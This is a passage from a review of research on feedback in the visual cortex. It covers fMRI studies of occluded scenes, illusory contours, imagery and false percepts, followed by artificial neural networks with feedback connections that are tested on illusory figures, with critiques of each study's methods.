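According to Bergmann, Petro and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical depth profiles in primary visual cortex for illusory and imaginary experiences*, the blood signal that fMRI measures probably comes largely from the energy neurons use to pass signals across synapses and along their dendrites (the branches that receive input), and less from the energy they use to fire. Feedback could therefore raise the signal in V1 without making any neuron there fire. Morgan, Petro and Muckli (2019) discuss this possibility in *Scene Representations Conveyed by Cortical Feedback to Early Visual Cortex*, citing animal research in which stimulating only the outermost dendrites of layer 5 neurons, where much of the feedback arrives, had almost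 no effect on firing. When feedforward input arrived at the same time, the neurons fired in bursts. An fMRI response in a part of V1 without visual input therefore shows that some signal reached it, but not that its neurons fired.

### Telling the layers apart

Scanners with a stronger magnet (7 tesla) can use voxels 0.8 millimetres across. The cortex is only a few millimetres thick, so most of these voxels still straddle more than one layer. Haarsma, Deveci and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers*, treated each voxel as a mixture:

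voxel signal = (deep share × deep signal) + (middle share × middle signal) + (superficial share × superficial signal) + error

An anatomical scan shows what share of each voxel lies in each cortical layer. If one voxel is 80% in the middle layers and 20% in the deep ones and has a signal of 1.8, while its neighbour has the opposite shares and a signal of 1.2, then without measurement error the middle signal must be 2 and the deep signal 1. Haarsma and colleagues solved the same problem for 500 voxels at a time, adding terms for the white matter below the cortex and the fluid above it.

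The middle compartment corresponds roughly to layer 4, so a response confined to the deep or superficial layers suggests feedback, with the same exceptions as in anatomical work. In imaging, the energy use of a neuron whose body is in layer 5 can also show up in the superficial layers, because its dendrites extend there. Larger blood vessels at the surface of the brain also strengthen the signal in the superficial layers whatever a person is looking at, so researchers have to compare conditions and not just layers.

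### A scene with a quarter hidden

In mice, a grating with a hole in it made V1 neurons fire. Fraser Smith and Lars Muckli ran a comparable experiment on people in 2010. They covered one quarter of each of three photographed scenes and found that a decoder could identify which scene a person was viewing from activity in the part of the visual cortex that represents the covered quarter.

Morgan and colleagues extended the design to 24 scenes, including beaches, forests and highways, with a white box over the lower right quarter of each. Eighteen people looked at the centre of the screen and reported each scene's category when the central mark changed colour. The researchers kept only voxels whose receptive fields lay inside the box. A decoder identified the scene significantly more often than chance (4.17%) from V1 activity in 15 of the 18 people and from V2 activity in 13.

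A decoder needs only some consistent difference between scenes, which could be quite unlike the missing trees or buildings, so decoding of this kind does not show that the hidden part of V1 holds anything like a picture. To find out what the activity represented, Morgan and colleagues asked 47 other people to draw what they thought was behind the box, allowing 25 seconds for each scene. They averaged the drawings and passed them through filters tuned to orientation and fineness of detail, much as V1 neurons are. They used the results to measure how much any two drawings differed, and compared this with how much the activity patterns for the same two scenes differed in the hidden part of V1.

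The drawings matched the V1 activity slightly better than a model that contained only the category of each scene (p = 0.048). A decoder could also classify the category of scenes it had not been trained on, but far less accurately than for scenes it had been trained on. The signal in the hidden region therefore mostly reflected the particular scene.

Morgan and colleagues also compared the activity with what was really behind the box. They ordered the scenes by how well the drawings matched the hidden contents, then tested 17 overlapping groups of eight scenes. The real contents did not predict the activity better than the drawings in any group, and in the most predictable scenes the drawings predicted it significantly better. These results fit the limit set by information theory, since the hidden contents were never in the image. The drawings' advantage may be partly due to their simplicity.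 Morgan and colleagues conclude that feedback conveys only a rough structure of the hidden region.

The drawings mostly continued edges that ran into the box, and lateral connections in V1 might do the same without feedback from higher areas. To test for this and for blood signals spilling over from neighbouring tissue, the researchers removed voxels near the border in steps, up to a strip 2.75 degrees wide in a box of about 9 by 7 degrees. Decoding stayed above chance and fell no faster than when they removed the same number of voxels at random. This makes spillover and short lateral connections unlikely as the main source. Signals could still pass along a chain of lateral connections, or feedback and lateral connections could work together. Unlike researchers working with mice, they did not switch off a higher area, so the case for feedback depends on ruling out the alternatives.

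The participants did not see the missing features, so Morgan and colleagues describe the effect as amodal completion. If they are right, early visual cortex can carry information about parts of a scene that the person doesn't see.

### Illusory figures and the attention problem

People who look at a Kanizsa figure see a shape that is not drawn in it. In 2014, Peter Kok and Floris de Lange reported that a Kanizsa triangle raised the fMRI signal in the part of V1 that represents the triangle and lowered it in the parts that represent the notched discs. In 2016, Kok and colleagues traced the rise to the deep layers of V1, which receive feedback.

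Attention could also raise the signal at the right place, and De Haas and Schwarzkopf (2018) argue in *Spatially selective responses to Kanizsa and occlusion stimuli in human visual cortex* that this may explain many of these results. Seven people, including both researchers, watched a bar sweep across a grey square surrounded by a picture of bricks. In one condition, the bar was an illusory figure that seemed to lie on top of the square. In another, it passed out of sight behind the square. In a control condition, it was real but only slightly darker than its background.

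All three bars produced responses in V1, V2 and V3 that followed the bar's position, and the fit improved from V1 to V3 for all three. Responses to the illusory and hidden bars were not significantly weaker or noisier than responses to the faint real one. De Haas and Schwarzkopf suggest that the responses have a common cause, which could be attention to wherever people think the bar is. Attention is known to produce position-specific responses that also grow from V1 to V3.

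Giving people a demanding task elsewhere on the screen can't easily rule this out, because they may still attend to the bar a little, and if the task absorbed them completely, they might stop perceiving the illusion as well. However, the argument depends on finding no differences between conditions in seven people with very noisy data, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed subtle ones. Attention to a location also can't easily explain why brain activity corresponding to a hidden quarter of a scene matches drawings of that scene, so the objection is strongest against studies that report only where the signal rose.

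### Why the signal falls at the discs

Kok and de Lange tentatively explained their result by predictive coding. On this account, a higher area infers a triangle and predicts the input to V1. At the discs, the prediction matches the input, so there is little error and activity falls. In the gap, the higher area predicts an edge that the input lacks, so activity rises. At least part of that rise could therefore signal that an expected edge is missing, rather than represent an edge.

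Pieter Moors proposed another explanation in 2015, based on the order of the images. Participants had seen complete black discs between presentations of the notched discs. When the notches lined up, people could perceive three discs that never changed, with a triangle flashing on and off in front of them. When the notches pointed elsewhere, the discs seemed to change shape. Neurons respond less to something that stays the same, which is called adaptation, so discs that seem unchanged should produce a weaker signal.

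*Amodal completion instead of predictive coding can explain activity suppression*, which de Lange co-authored, tested the two explanations in 16 people. In half of the blocks, the notched discs alternated with complete discs, as before. In the other half, they alternated with an empty screen, so there were no lasting discs to perceive. Predictive coding implies the signal should fall in both cases, because the notches are equally predictable from the triangle.

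With complete discs, the researchers found the original pattern. At the illusory contour, the signal was higher than with misaligned notches, by 0.45 standard deviations in V1 and 0.57 in V2. At the discs, it was lower by 0.16 in V1 and 0.22 in V2. With the empty screen, the reduction at the discs disappeared. The signal at the contour was still higher in V2, by 0.33, but the illusion's effect in V1 no longer differed significantly between locations.

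The smaller rise at the contour suggests that the illusion may have been weaker with the empty screen, which could also have reduced any suppression. The researchers reply that the effect at the discs turned slightly positive rather than just shrinking. In their analysis of V2, the data were about three times as probable if the illusion had no effect at the discs as if it had one, which is moderate support for adaptation over predictive coding. This result counts against only one piece of evidence for predictive coding.

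Moors's explanation also relies on perceptual completion. Each disc alternated between full and notched whether or not an illusory triangle appeared. If neurons adapted more when the triangle appeared, the visual system must have treated each disc as still whole, including the quarter the triangle seemed to cover.

### Feedback from a later visual area

The lateral occipital cortex (LOC) is a later visual area that responds to objects and whose neurons have large receptive fields. It is a plausible source of feedback about illusory shapes. Chen, Weidner and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback from lateral occipital cortex to V1/V2 triggers object completion*, used a method called dynamic causal modelling to estimate the direction of influence between LOC and early visual cortex from fMRI data. The method fits equations of roughly this form:

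rate of change of activity = (fixed connections + extra connection strength for this figure) × current activity + visual input

The method then predicts the blood signal that each set of equations would produce and compares the prediction with the recording. Twenty people viewed either a Kanizsa diamond or four discs with their notches facing outwards. Chen and colleagues compared three models, in which the figure changed the connections from V1/V2 to LOC, from LOC to V1/V2, or in both directions. The feedback model (LOC to V1/V2) had the highest protected exceedance probability, at 0.81 against 0.10 and 0.09 for the others. This is the probability that a model is the most common of the three across people, after allowing for the possibility that the apparent differences between models are due to chance.

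In the winning model, the Kanizsa diamond strengthened the feedback connection by 0.19 hertz on average, compared with 0.02 for the other figure. The increase was similar whether participants judged a dot's position relative to the figure or only the dot's brightness. This is weak evidence that attention to the figure doesn't explain the increase, since participants may have attended to the figure even when judging brightness.

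The method picks the best of the models that the researchers supply and, despite the word "causal" in its name, does not intervene in the brain. None of the three models included lateral connections within V1 or a separate source of attention. The analysis also treated V1 and V2 as a single region, so it can't show which of them received the feedback. Average signal strength differed between the two figures in LOC but not in the combined V1 and V2 region. In a supplementary analysis using a related method, the feedback effect was reliable only in the right hemisphere.

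Other methods give the feedback account more support. Chen and colleagues cite magnetic recordings from outside the head, which are fast enough to follow the order of events. Activity specific to Kanizsa figures peaked in LOC at about 155 milliseconds and then appeared to spread back towards V1 and V2. They also cite Wokke and colleagues, who used magnetic pulses to disrupt either area while people discriminated illusory figures. Disrupting LOC impaired performance early, and disrupting V1/V2 impaired it later. This experiment intervened on the areas instead of only recording from them, and its timing is hard to explain if V1 and V2 complete the figure first and then pass it on. It does not show what the later activity in V1 and V2 represents.

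### Blurred pictures

In a Kanizsa figure or a partly covered scene, the visible part of the image strongly suggests what is missing. Blur is a harder case because it removes fine detail from the whole image. A viewer may still recognise an aeroplane from the remaining shapes, but can only fill in the details of its windows from what they have learned.

Abdelhack and Kamitani (2018), in *Sharpening of Hierarchical Visual Feature Representations of Blurred Images*, tested whether the brain restores any of this detail. They compared brain activity with pictures by expressing both as activations of AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward image-recognition network. To do this, they trained decoders to predict AlexNet's activations from fMRI signals recorded while five people viewed 1,000 sharp photographs. The participants then viewed new pictures, each at three levels of blur, from most to least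 blurred, and finally in focus, so that they saw the blurred versions before the sharp one.

For each blurred picture, the researchers asked whether the decoded features were closer to AlexNet's activations for the sharp original or for the blurred version on the screen. Decoding adds errors of its own, so they made the same comparison for AlexNet's activations to the blurred picture with a matching amount of random noise. They defined the

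feature gain = (match to sharp − match to blurred) from the brain − (match to sharp − match to blurred) from noisy AlexNet

As an invented example, suppose the decoded features correlate at 0.30 with the sharp picture and 0.25 with the blurred one, while the noisy AlexNet features correlate at 0.20 with the sharp picture and 0.30 with the blurred one. The gain is (0.30 − 0.25) − (0.20 − 0.30) = 0.15. A positive gain means that the decoded features are more similar to the sharp picture, relative to the blurred one, than the noisy AlexNet features are.

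The gain was significantly positive in 17 of the 24 combinations of network layer and blur level, and largest in the last three layers. When the researchers analysed visual areas separately, they found no significant gain for AlexNet's first layer, which responds to simple features such as edges. The gain therefore reflects fairly abstract features more than restored contours. In one condition, participants knew that every picture would show an aeroplane, bird, car, cat or dog. They named 235 of 300 blurred pictures correctly, compared with 92 of 300 without this information, and the gain was larger in three of the eight layers. However, the pictures differed between the two conditions, and guessing is easier with only five options. Whether participants recognised a picture correctly made little difference to the gain.

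Abdelhack and Kamitani attribute the sharpening to feedback, lateral connections or both, and their data can't separate the two. Feedforward processing could also explain it. AlexNet learned from ordinary photographs, and a feedforward system with more experience of blur could have learned to extract sharper features from the same image. People have a lifetime of such experience, so the brain could differ from AlexNet without using feedback.

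Some of the sharpening could come from the decoders, which were trained only on brain responses to sharp pictures. Coarse shapes and fine details occur together in sharp pictures, so a decoder could learn to predict the details from voxels that respond only to the shapes. Given a blurred aeroplane, it might then add details that were absent from the brain activity. The researchers checked for a general bias towards natural images and found that the decoded features matched the correct original better than they matched other pictures. However, a decoder that adds the usual details of the right object would also pass that check. Training the decoders on responses to blurred pictures as well would help to distinguish sharpening in the brain from sharpening by the decoders.

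### Expected gratings and false ones

Haarsma and colleagues used random visual noise, which contains no object to sharpen, to compare what people expect with what they mistakenly see. A high or low tone signalled to 25 participants which way a grating would tilt. The screen then showed noise for 33 milliseconds, with a very faint grating in it on half the trials. After each trial, participants chose a tilt and rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were that they had seen a grating.

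The participants thought about 14% of trials contained only noise, when the true figure was 50%. On 36% of the noise-only trials, they rated their confidence as 3 ("probably") or 4 ("sure"). The tone had little influence on these false percepts. The reported tilt matched the tone 53% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.07), and the slight excess came from a few people who had worked out what the tones meant.

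To find the cortical layers involved, the researchers measured whether voxels that preferred the expected or reported tilt responded more than voxels that preferred the other tilt. In V2, this difference appeared in the deep and superficial layers for the expected tilt, with effects of about 0.47 and 0.36 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. For the tilt of confident false percepts, it appeared in the middle layers, with an effect of about 0.69. It did not appear in any layer for low-confidence guesses.

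Activity in the V2 layers that receive feedback thus reflected the expected tilt, but this barely affected what people thought they saw. The tilt they falsely saw lacked that feedback signature. Haarsma and colleagues suggest that it came from chance fluctuations in the feedforward input. If so, people can perceive a feature that is absent from the image without higher areas supplying it.

The noise could have contained a faint tilt. The researchers chose four noise patterns with little energy at any orientation, but people still read three of them as tilting a particular way, in 63% to 71% of cases. The middle-layer effect remained when the analysis gave each pattern equal weight for both tilts.

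I would not treat the middle-layer response as proof of a feedforward origin.

The real gratings produced a significant signal only in V2's superficial layers, which is odd if the middle layers register input from the eye. False percepts and expectations did not differ significantly in the deep and superficial layers, so false percepts may also have involved weak feedback. Feedback could also have reached V1 or the thalamus first and then travelled forward into V2's middle layers. Haarsma and colleagues found no such signal in V1, but their broad gratings suited V2 better, and they accept that a null result cannot rule out this route.

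Expectation may have had an effect in another way. Participants tended to report the same tilt as on the previous trial, even when there was only noise, and they strongly expected some grating to appear. The tones tested only one kind of prior, which was mostly unconscious. In an online version with 100 people, 22 worked out what the tones meant, and 58% of their false percepts matched the tone, compared with 52% for the rest.

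### Imagined colours

Mental imagery involves almost no external stimulus. Bergmann and colleagues compared it with an illusion in the same people, using a 7-tesla scanner and dividing V1 into six overlapping depths. In the imagery task, a letter cued participants to imagine a red or green disc inside a faint grey circle. In the illusion, called neon colour spreading, four sets of rings each had their inward-facing quarter coloured red or green. Participants saw a tinted square extending across the empty space between the coloured quarters.

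The participants were unusually good at imagery. In a preliminary test, people imagined a colour, then looked at red with one eye and green with the other. They usually see only one colour at a time in this test, and tend to see the one they imagined. The researchers invited only those who saw the imagined colour on at least 60% of trials, which was 21 of 55 people for the first experiment and 11 of 52 for the second. They analysed data from 16 people in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Some people took part in both experiments.

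A decoder then classified the colour as red or green at each depth, with chance accuracy at 0.50. In the first experiment, the imagined disc was at the centre of view and the illusory edges were further out, so the two results came from different parts of V1. The second experiment moved the illusion sideways so that one edge crossed the centre and the two could be compared within the same region.

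| What participants saw or imagined | Experiment 1 (16 people) | Experiment 2 (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined colour | 0.60, deepest level | 0.60, two deepest levels |
| Illusory colour | 0.59, second level from the surface | 0.59, second level from the surface |
| Same figure with a white outline that weakens the illusion | Not significant | 0.56, outermost level |
| Real coloured disc | Significant at every level | Significant at every level |

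These accuracies are modest, but the difference in depth between imagery and illusion was significant across the two experiments (p < 0.001). The stronger signal near the surface cannot explain this difference, because the imagined colour could be decoded where the signal was weakest. Some participants showed imagery in the superficial layers, and Bergmann and colleagues warn that the lack of a significant group result there does not prove imagery is absent.

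The illusion appeared in the superficial layers, which conflicts with Kok and colleagues' finding of a Kanizsa response in the deep layers. The earlier study measured the overall strength of the signal, whereas Bergmann and colleagues decoded its pattern and used colours instead of oriented figures. Either difference might explain the conflict. For now, the layer in which an illusory feature appears does not reliably show which higher area supplied it.

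Bergmann and colleagues next trained a decoder on one condition and tested it on another. A decoder trained on illusory colours could classify real ones, but only from activity in the superficial layers. This supports the view that V1 represents illusory and real colours in partly the same way. Decoding between imagined colours and either real or illusory ones failed in both directions. Activity in the deep layers thus differed between "imagine red" and "imagine green", but the experiment did not establish that this difference represented colour. It might have reflected the instruction or some other difference between the tasks.

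In an earlier study by other researchers, a decoder trained on seen gratings also worked when people mentally rotated gratings. Bergmann and colleagues suggest that rotating an image may differ from holding a still one in mind, because people who cannot form mental images do about as well as others on rotation tasks.

*Generative feedback explains distinct brain activity codes for seen and mental images* (Breedlove et al., 2020) gives one reason to expect different codes for seen and imagined pictures. It uses a generative model in which imagery is feedback from abstract descriptions down to early visual areas. Suppose a unit in a higher area responds equally to a small square anywhere within a 2-degree region. Its feedback cannot specify where in that region an imagined square lies, so the activity it produces in V1 will be less precise than activity from a real square. The researchers tested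 this with fMRI while people viewed and imagined pictures. Voxels in early visual areas had larger receptive fields and preferred coarser detail during imagery than during viewing.

Their model can explain why a decoder trained on seen pictures might generalise poorly to imagery even if imagery carries pictorial content in V1. It explains less about Bergmann and colleagues' discs, because a large patch of uniform red has little spatial detail to lose. Layer-by-layer scans of people imagining shapes of different sizes could show whether decoders generalise from sight to imagery when the detail is coarse enough for feedback to preserve it.

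## Networks built with feedback connections

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and remove only its feedback, which is more precise than silencing a whole area of an animal's brain. They can therefore test whether feedback can produce an illusory contour in the network's early activations, although a brain may produce one differently.

### Feedforward networks and illusory figures

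Work on feedback networks followed a negative result for a feedforward one. In *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) took AlexNet, trained as usual on photographs, replaced its last layer with a single unit, and trained only the connections to that unit. The network had to distinguish "fat" shapes, whose sides bulge outwards, from "thin" ones, whose sides curve inwards. Each of the 22,000 training pictures contained four notched discs connected by drawn curves. The network misclassified 2.7% of new pictures of this kind.

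The researchers then removed the drawn curves, so that only the angles of the notches distinguished fat from thin. They added random speckle to 100,000 test pictures and correlated the speckle at each pixel with the activity of the output unit. When people do this task, speckle in the gaps between the discs influences their answers, which suggests they use the contour they see there. In AlexNet, only speckle at the discs influenced the output. With the drawn curves present, speckle along the curves influenced it too, so the method could detect the use of a contour.

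This is good evidence about how the network reached its answers, but weaker evidence about what its middle layers represented. Every training picture contained both the angled notches and a curve, so the new output unit could have learned to ignore any contour that earlier layers supplied. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, called the claim in Baker and colleagues' title "too strong" for a similar reason, and compared internal activations directly.

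They used simpler figures than Kanizsa's: a complete triangle, the three corners of a triangle with the middles of the sides missing, and the same corners turned so that they no longer lined up. For a network called Inception, which had also learned from photographs, they calculated

closure = similarity(aligned corners, complete triangle) − similarity(disordered corners, complete triangle)

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions. Closure was positive and generally grew as the visible corner pieces became longer. The triangles in each comparison had different angles and positions, so shared pixels could not explain the result. The same network showed no closure after training on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels, and only weak closure before any training.

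Two figures can produce similar activations without the network filling in the missing edge. Suppose a layer has three units, which respond to any line, to corners that line up, and to an edge halfway along a side. The complete triangle gives the activations (1, 1, 1), the aligned corners (1, 1, 0) and the disordered corners (1, 0, 0). The aligned and disordered corners have similarities of 0.82 and 0.58 to the complete triangle, so closure, the difference between the two, is 0.24, even though the unit for the missing edge is inactive for both. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (Pang, O'May and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection, which applies to any study that reports only overall similarity.

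In a standard feedforward network, only units in later layers have receptive fields large enough to reach the discs, so only they can respond to how the notches are arranged. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Closure was weaker in Inception's shallower layers, and in a small network it appeared only in the last layer before the output, where each unit could use information from the whole image.

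Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks Trained with Object Recognition*, nevertheless report illusory shapes in early layers. They searched for an image that would reproduce a network's activations to an illusory figure, while constraining the pixels where the discs had been. The search produced visible shapes from the early layers of several recognition networks, but not from untrained networks or control figures. Units at the border of a disc could explain this, because their receptive fields contain part of a notch and part of the gap. If these units respond much as they would to a real edge, the search may extend that edge across the gap. In that case, the activations contain evidence for a contour near the discs, and the search adds at least some of the contour between them.

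### How a prediction activates a silent unit

Pang and colleagues built a small network to test whether feedback would produce the illusion. It has three encoding layers, which carry signals forward, and three decoding layers, which carry predictions back. The first pass is purely feedforward. After that, the network repeatedly updates each encoding layer by this rule, with the symbols simplified here:

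e(t + 1) = βf + λd + (1 − β − λ)e(t) − αg

Here e(t) is the layer's activation at step t. The feedforward drive, f, comes from multiplying the activations of the layer below by learned weights and setting negative results to zero. The prediction, d, comes from the activations of the layer above in the same way. The term with e(t) carries over part of the old activation, so the layer changes gradually.

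The layer also predicts the activity of the layer below it. In the last term, g measures how much a small increase in the layer's activation would increase the error of that prediction, so subtracting αg moves the layer towards activations that predict the layer below more accurately. In the main experiments, β was 0.2 and λ and α were both 0.1. The top encoding layer has no layer above it, so it receives no feedback.

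Consider one unit in the gap with no feedforward drive, so that f = 0. It starts at zero and receives a constant prediction of 1 from above. With the error correction off (α = 0), its first three activations are

e(1) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.1

e(2) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17

e(3) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.219

At each step, the unit gains 0.1 from the prediction and loses 30% of its old activation. These balance when 0.3e = 0.1, so the unit settles at one third. If λ is zero, nothing activates the unit and it stays at zero. It would also stay at zero if the feedback were purely modulatory, so the illusion in this network depends on driving feedback.

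With α still at zero and constant inputs, any unit under this rule settles at

e = (βf + λd) / (β + λ)

With β = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, this is two thirds of the feedforward drive plus one third of the prediction. Bayes' rule gives the same weighted average for two independent sources of evidence with normally distributed errors, if the prediction's errors have twice the variance of the image's. But the researchers fixed the two weights in advance and applied them everywhere, so the image's weight can't rise in good light and fall in bad light, as it would for an ideal observer.

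The error correction pulls the unit back towards the image. Suppose the unit's activation, e, also serves as its prediction for a pixel below, and the true value of that pixel is 0. The squared error is e², and its gradient is 2e. With α = 0.1, the unit loses an extra 0.2e at every step and settles at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 instead of one third. With α = 0.2, it settles at about 0.14. The actual network also rescales the gradients to suit each layer's size, and its predictions change as the higher layers change. The two corrections still oppose each other, with one moving the activation towards what the higher layer predicts and the other towards what the image contains.

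### Training on squares and testing on illusions

Pang and colleagues first trained the network, without labels, to reconstruct small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset. This taught it which contours tend to occur together. They then added a classifier and trained the whole network on 10,000 simple pictures, half with a real square and half with four notched discs at random orientations. The training set left out two arrangements of the discs, one with all four notches facing inwards, which creates the illusory square, and one with all four facing outwards, which doesn't.

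The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to "square". The results for the feedback network are averages over nine trained copies.

| Network | Real square | Random discs | Discs facing outwards | Discs facing inwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Feedforward, enlarged (two versions) | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Feedback network, first pass | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
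| Feedback network, step 100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.201 | 0.478 |

The enlarged feedforward networks had about as many parameters as the feedback network, so parameter count alone does not explain the difference. The feedforward networks were trained only to classify, but the feedback network's first pass benefited from reconstruction training and still gave almost zero. However, none of these comparisons matched the amount of computation. By van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's unrolling argument, a hundred rounds of updating are equivalent to a very deep feedforward network. The table shows that some shallow feedforward networks did not produce the illusion, but feedforward computation may still be able to produce it.

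The most direct evidence that feedback matters in this network is that the illusion disappeared completely when the researchers set λ to zero at test time. A network might depend on feedback only because it was trained with it, so they also trained new networks without feedback. These did not show the illusion either. Turning off the feedforward drive after the first pass weakened the illusion but did not eliminate it.

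The error correction had the opposite effect, as the single-unit example suggests. A larger α reduced both the probability of "square" and the brightness of the illusory figure in the network's reconstruction. Setting α to zero left the probability almost unchanged and made the figure brighter. Predictive coding, as Rao and Ballard formulated it in 1999, includes both kinds of correction, but Pang and colleagues found that only one is necessary for the illusion. They acknowledge that a network with α = 0 is essentially an ordinary feedback network. Their results therefore support driving feedback more than predictive coding in particular.

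Whether feedback produces the illusion also depends on what the network has learned. Networks trained only on squares and discs responded similarly to the inward-facing and outward-facing arrangements. Networks trained only on photographs produced some of the illusory brightness when the researchers changed the settings to β = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and α = 0. With those values, the single unit in the gap would settle at two thirds instead of one third, so the size of the illusion depends partly on a setting that the researchers chose.

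Pang and colleagues used the same settings to add feedback to VGG, a deeper recognition network with 11 layers, without changing its feedforward weights. An illusory square appeared in the reconstruction and disappeared when they removed the feedback. But the square also faded after a number of steps with the feedback still on, which did not happen in the small network. They suggest that the larger network may be less stable because it never trained over repeated updates, and that it might start to fill in texture it has learned from photographs.

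### Whether the network "sees" the square

Pang and colleagues write that their model "really 'sees' the illusion". They base this on the reconstruction, the image that the first encoding layer predicts through its feedback weights. The input stays fixed. They compared the brightness of two pixels just inside the expected square with two just outside it, at the middle of each side. In the original picture, all four pixels are equally bright. In the reconstruction, the inside was brighter when the discs were dark and darker when the discs were light, which matches what people report.

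The difference was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly 3% to 7% of the 0.3 to 0.6 measured for a real square. The illusory brightness that people see in a Kanizsa figure is also much weaker than a drawn square, so the small size of the difference alone is not a reason to dismiss the result. The difference was also reliable, at five to ten times the value for outward-facing or random discs. But the word "sees" obscures how much weaker the network's representation was than that of a real square.

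A simpler process could produce the same step. Feedback from layers with large receptive fields is imprecise and may smear the dark discs into the gaps. Between two inward-facing discs, the part of each disc just outside the square is dark and the part just inside is missing, so smearing would darken the outside more than the inside. Outward-facing discs have both parts, so smearing would darken the two sides equally, and random discs would show no difference on average. Pang and colleagues found this pattern, which would also depend on feedback and shrink under stronger error correction if smearing caused it.

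Smearing is only a possible explanation, but widening the gaps would be a fairly easy way to test it. A smear should fade quickly with distance from the discs, whereas a completed contour should reach the middle of the gap. The brightness measure covers four places on the outline and does not measure orientation, so researchers could also look for units in the gap that respond selectively to the orientation of the illusory edge, as Shin and colleagues did in mice.

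The classifier provides separate evidence, but feedback also raised its "square" probability for the outward-facing discs, from almost zero to 0.201. People see no square there, so some of the increase for the inward-facing discs probably has nothing to do with an illusory contour. During training, every picture of notched discs was irregular and every square was regular. The classifier may have learned to treat regularity as a sign of a square, and both new arrangements are regular. The difference between them, 0.277, is a better estimate of the effect of the inward-facing notches, though even that could reflect the corners the notches suggest rather than the edges between those corners.

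The average for the illusory figure also stayed below one half. Pang and colleagues reply that people wouldn't classify a Kanizsa figure as a real square either, because they can see that it consists of notched discs. That is a fair point about the task, but it also means the classification cannot establish what the network represents. A stronger test would combine the two measures. If an illusory contour drives the classification, selectively removing activity in the gaps should lower the "square" probability for inward-facing discs and leave it unchanged for outward-facing discs.

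### Other networks with feedback

An earlier network, PredNet, learned by predicting the next frame of a video. Its developers, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, showed it illusory contours and compared its units' responses with recordings from monkeys. Pang and colleagues describe the time courses as comparable. These unit responses are closer to the physiological evidence than a classifier's output is, and PredNet was not trained on squares or discs. But Pang and colleagues point out that inward-facing corners might also explain the responses. A response in the gap could also represent a prediction error rather than a contour, as it could in the brain.

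Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, built a larger feedback network to recognise abutting gratings. In these pictures, one set of parallel lines stops at a boundary and another set, shifted sideways, begins on the other side. People see an edge along the boundary, although none is drawn. The network has four stages that loosely correspond to V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area in primates that responds to objects. Each stage except the last receives feedback from the one after it.

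The researchers trained the network on ordinary handwritten digits and tested it on digits whose outlines were defined only by abutting gratings. They used four line orientations and six spacings, and added the network's components one at a time. Each average below is taken over the 24 published accuracies for one version of the network. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Version of the network | Average accuracy on illusory digits |
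|---|---|
| Small receptive fields, no feedback | 19% |
| Larger receptive fields, no feedback | 21% |
| The same with feedback | 27% |
| With input at several spatial scales | 54% |
| With an attention module that combines forward and feedback signals | 62% |
| With additional training to detect edges | 73% |

Adding feedback improved accuracy in 14 of the 24 conditions and reduced it in the other ten. For example, it raised accuracy from 14% to 41% for one diagonal orientation at the widest spacing, but lowered it from 57% to 50% for horizontal lines at a six-pixel spacing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feedback contributes to the perception of illusory contours. The modest average gain supports this conclusion for their network, but most of the improvement came with later additions. Those additions may work partly through feedback, which every later version included. Testing the multi-scale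 input and edge training in a purely feedforward version would show how much they depend on feedback.

The full network's accuracy also varied sharply with the spacing between lines, averaging about 99% at six pixels, 35% at 12 and 88% at 14. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a perceptual bias and note that people's responses to these figures also depend on spacing. But the rise from 35% to 88% with two extra pixels suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how well the spacing matches the network's filters. The experiment measured whether the final answer was correct, so it does not establish that feedback activated early units along the illusory edge.

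### Feedback in models of V1 and V2

Other researchers derive feedback from a generative model instead of adding it to a recognition network. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* describes a deep hierarchical model of V1 and V2 that learns from natural images without labels. Its V2 units become sensitive to textures, as real V2 neurons are. The model's inference produces top-down influences on V1. These change the average responses of V1 units and their noise correlations, which measure how much the responses of different units vary together when the image stays the same.

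A change in an average response is not necessarily a new feature. Biswas and Coen-Cagli (2026), in *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics*, give a detailed example of this. Their model alternates between estimating the local features of an image and dividing the image into segments, such as an animal and its background. Each new division changes what the model expects at every point, and the mean response of a unit becomes

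mean response = π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + ...

where π₁ is the probability that the point belongs to the first segment and m₁ is the response the unit would have if it did. As an invented example, suppose m₁ = 2 and m₂ = 6. At first, the two segments are equally likely and the mean response is 4. If the model then becomes 90% certain of the first segment, the response falls to 2.4. The image has not changed, but the interpretation has.

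In simulations with natural images, this process reproduced three properties of V1 activity recorded while an animal views a still picture: a fast initial rise in the response, a later decline, and a gradual fall in variability from trial to trial. Biswas and Coen-Cagli fitted no parameters to neural data, which makes the match more impressive. They describe the influence of the segments as modulatory feedback, and their simulations use photographs with features present throughout. A Kanizsa figure would be a useful next test, since a segment that included the blank centre could change the expected features there. For now, the model is better evidence that feedback reinterprets existing features than that it creates missing ones.

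### Completing a hidden region without feedback

The clearest examples of networks that fill in missing content are image-completion networks, which produce the rest of an incomplete picture. In *A self-supervised deep neural network for image completion resembles early visual cortex*, Svanera, Morgan and colleagues (2021) trained such a network on about 107,000 scenes to reconstruct the lower right quarter from the other three. They compared the network with brain activity that Morgan and colleagues had recorded while people viewed a different set of scenes with one quarter hidden.

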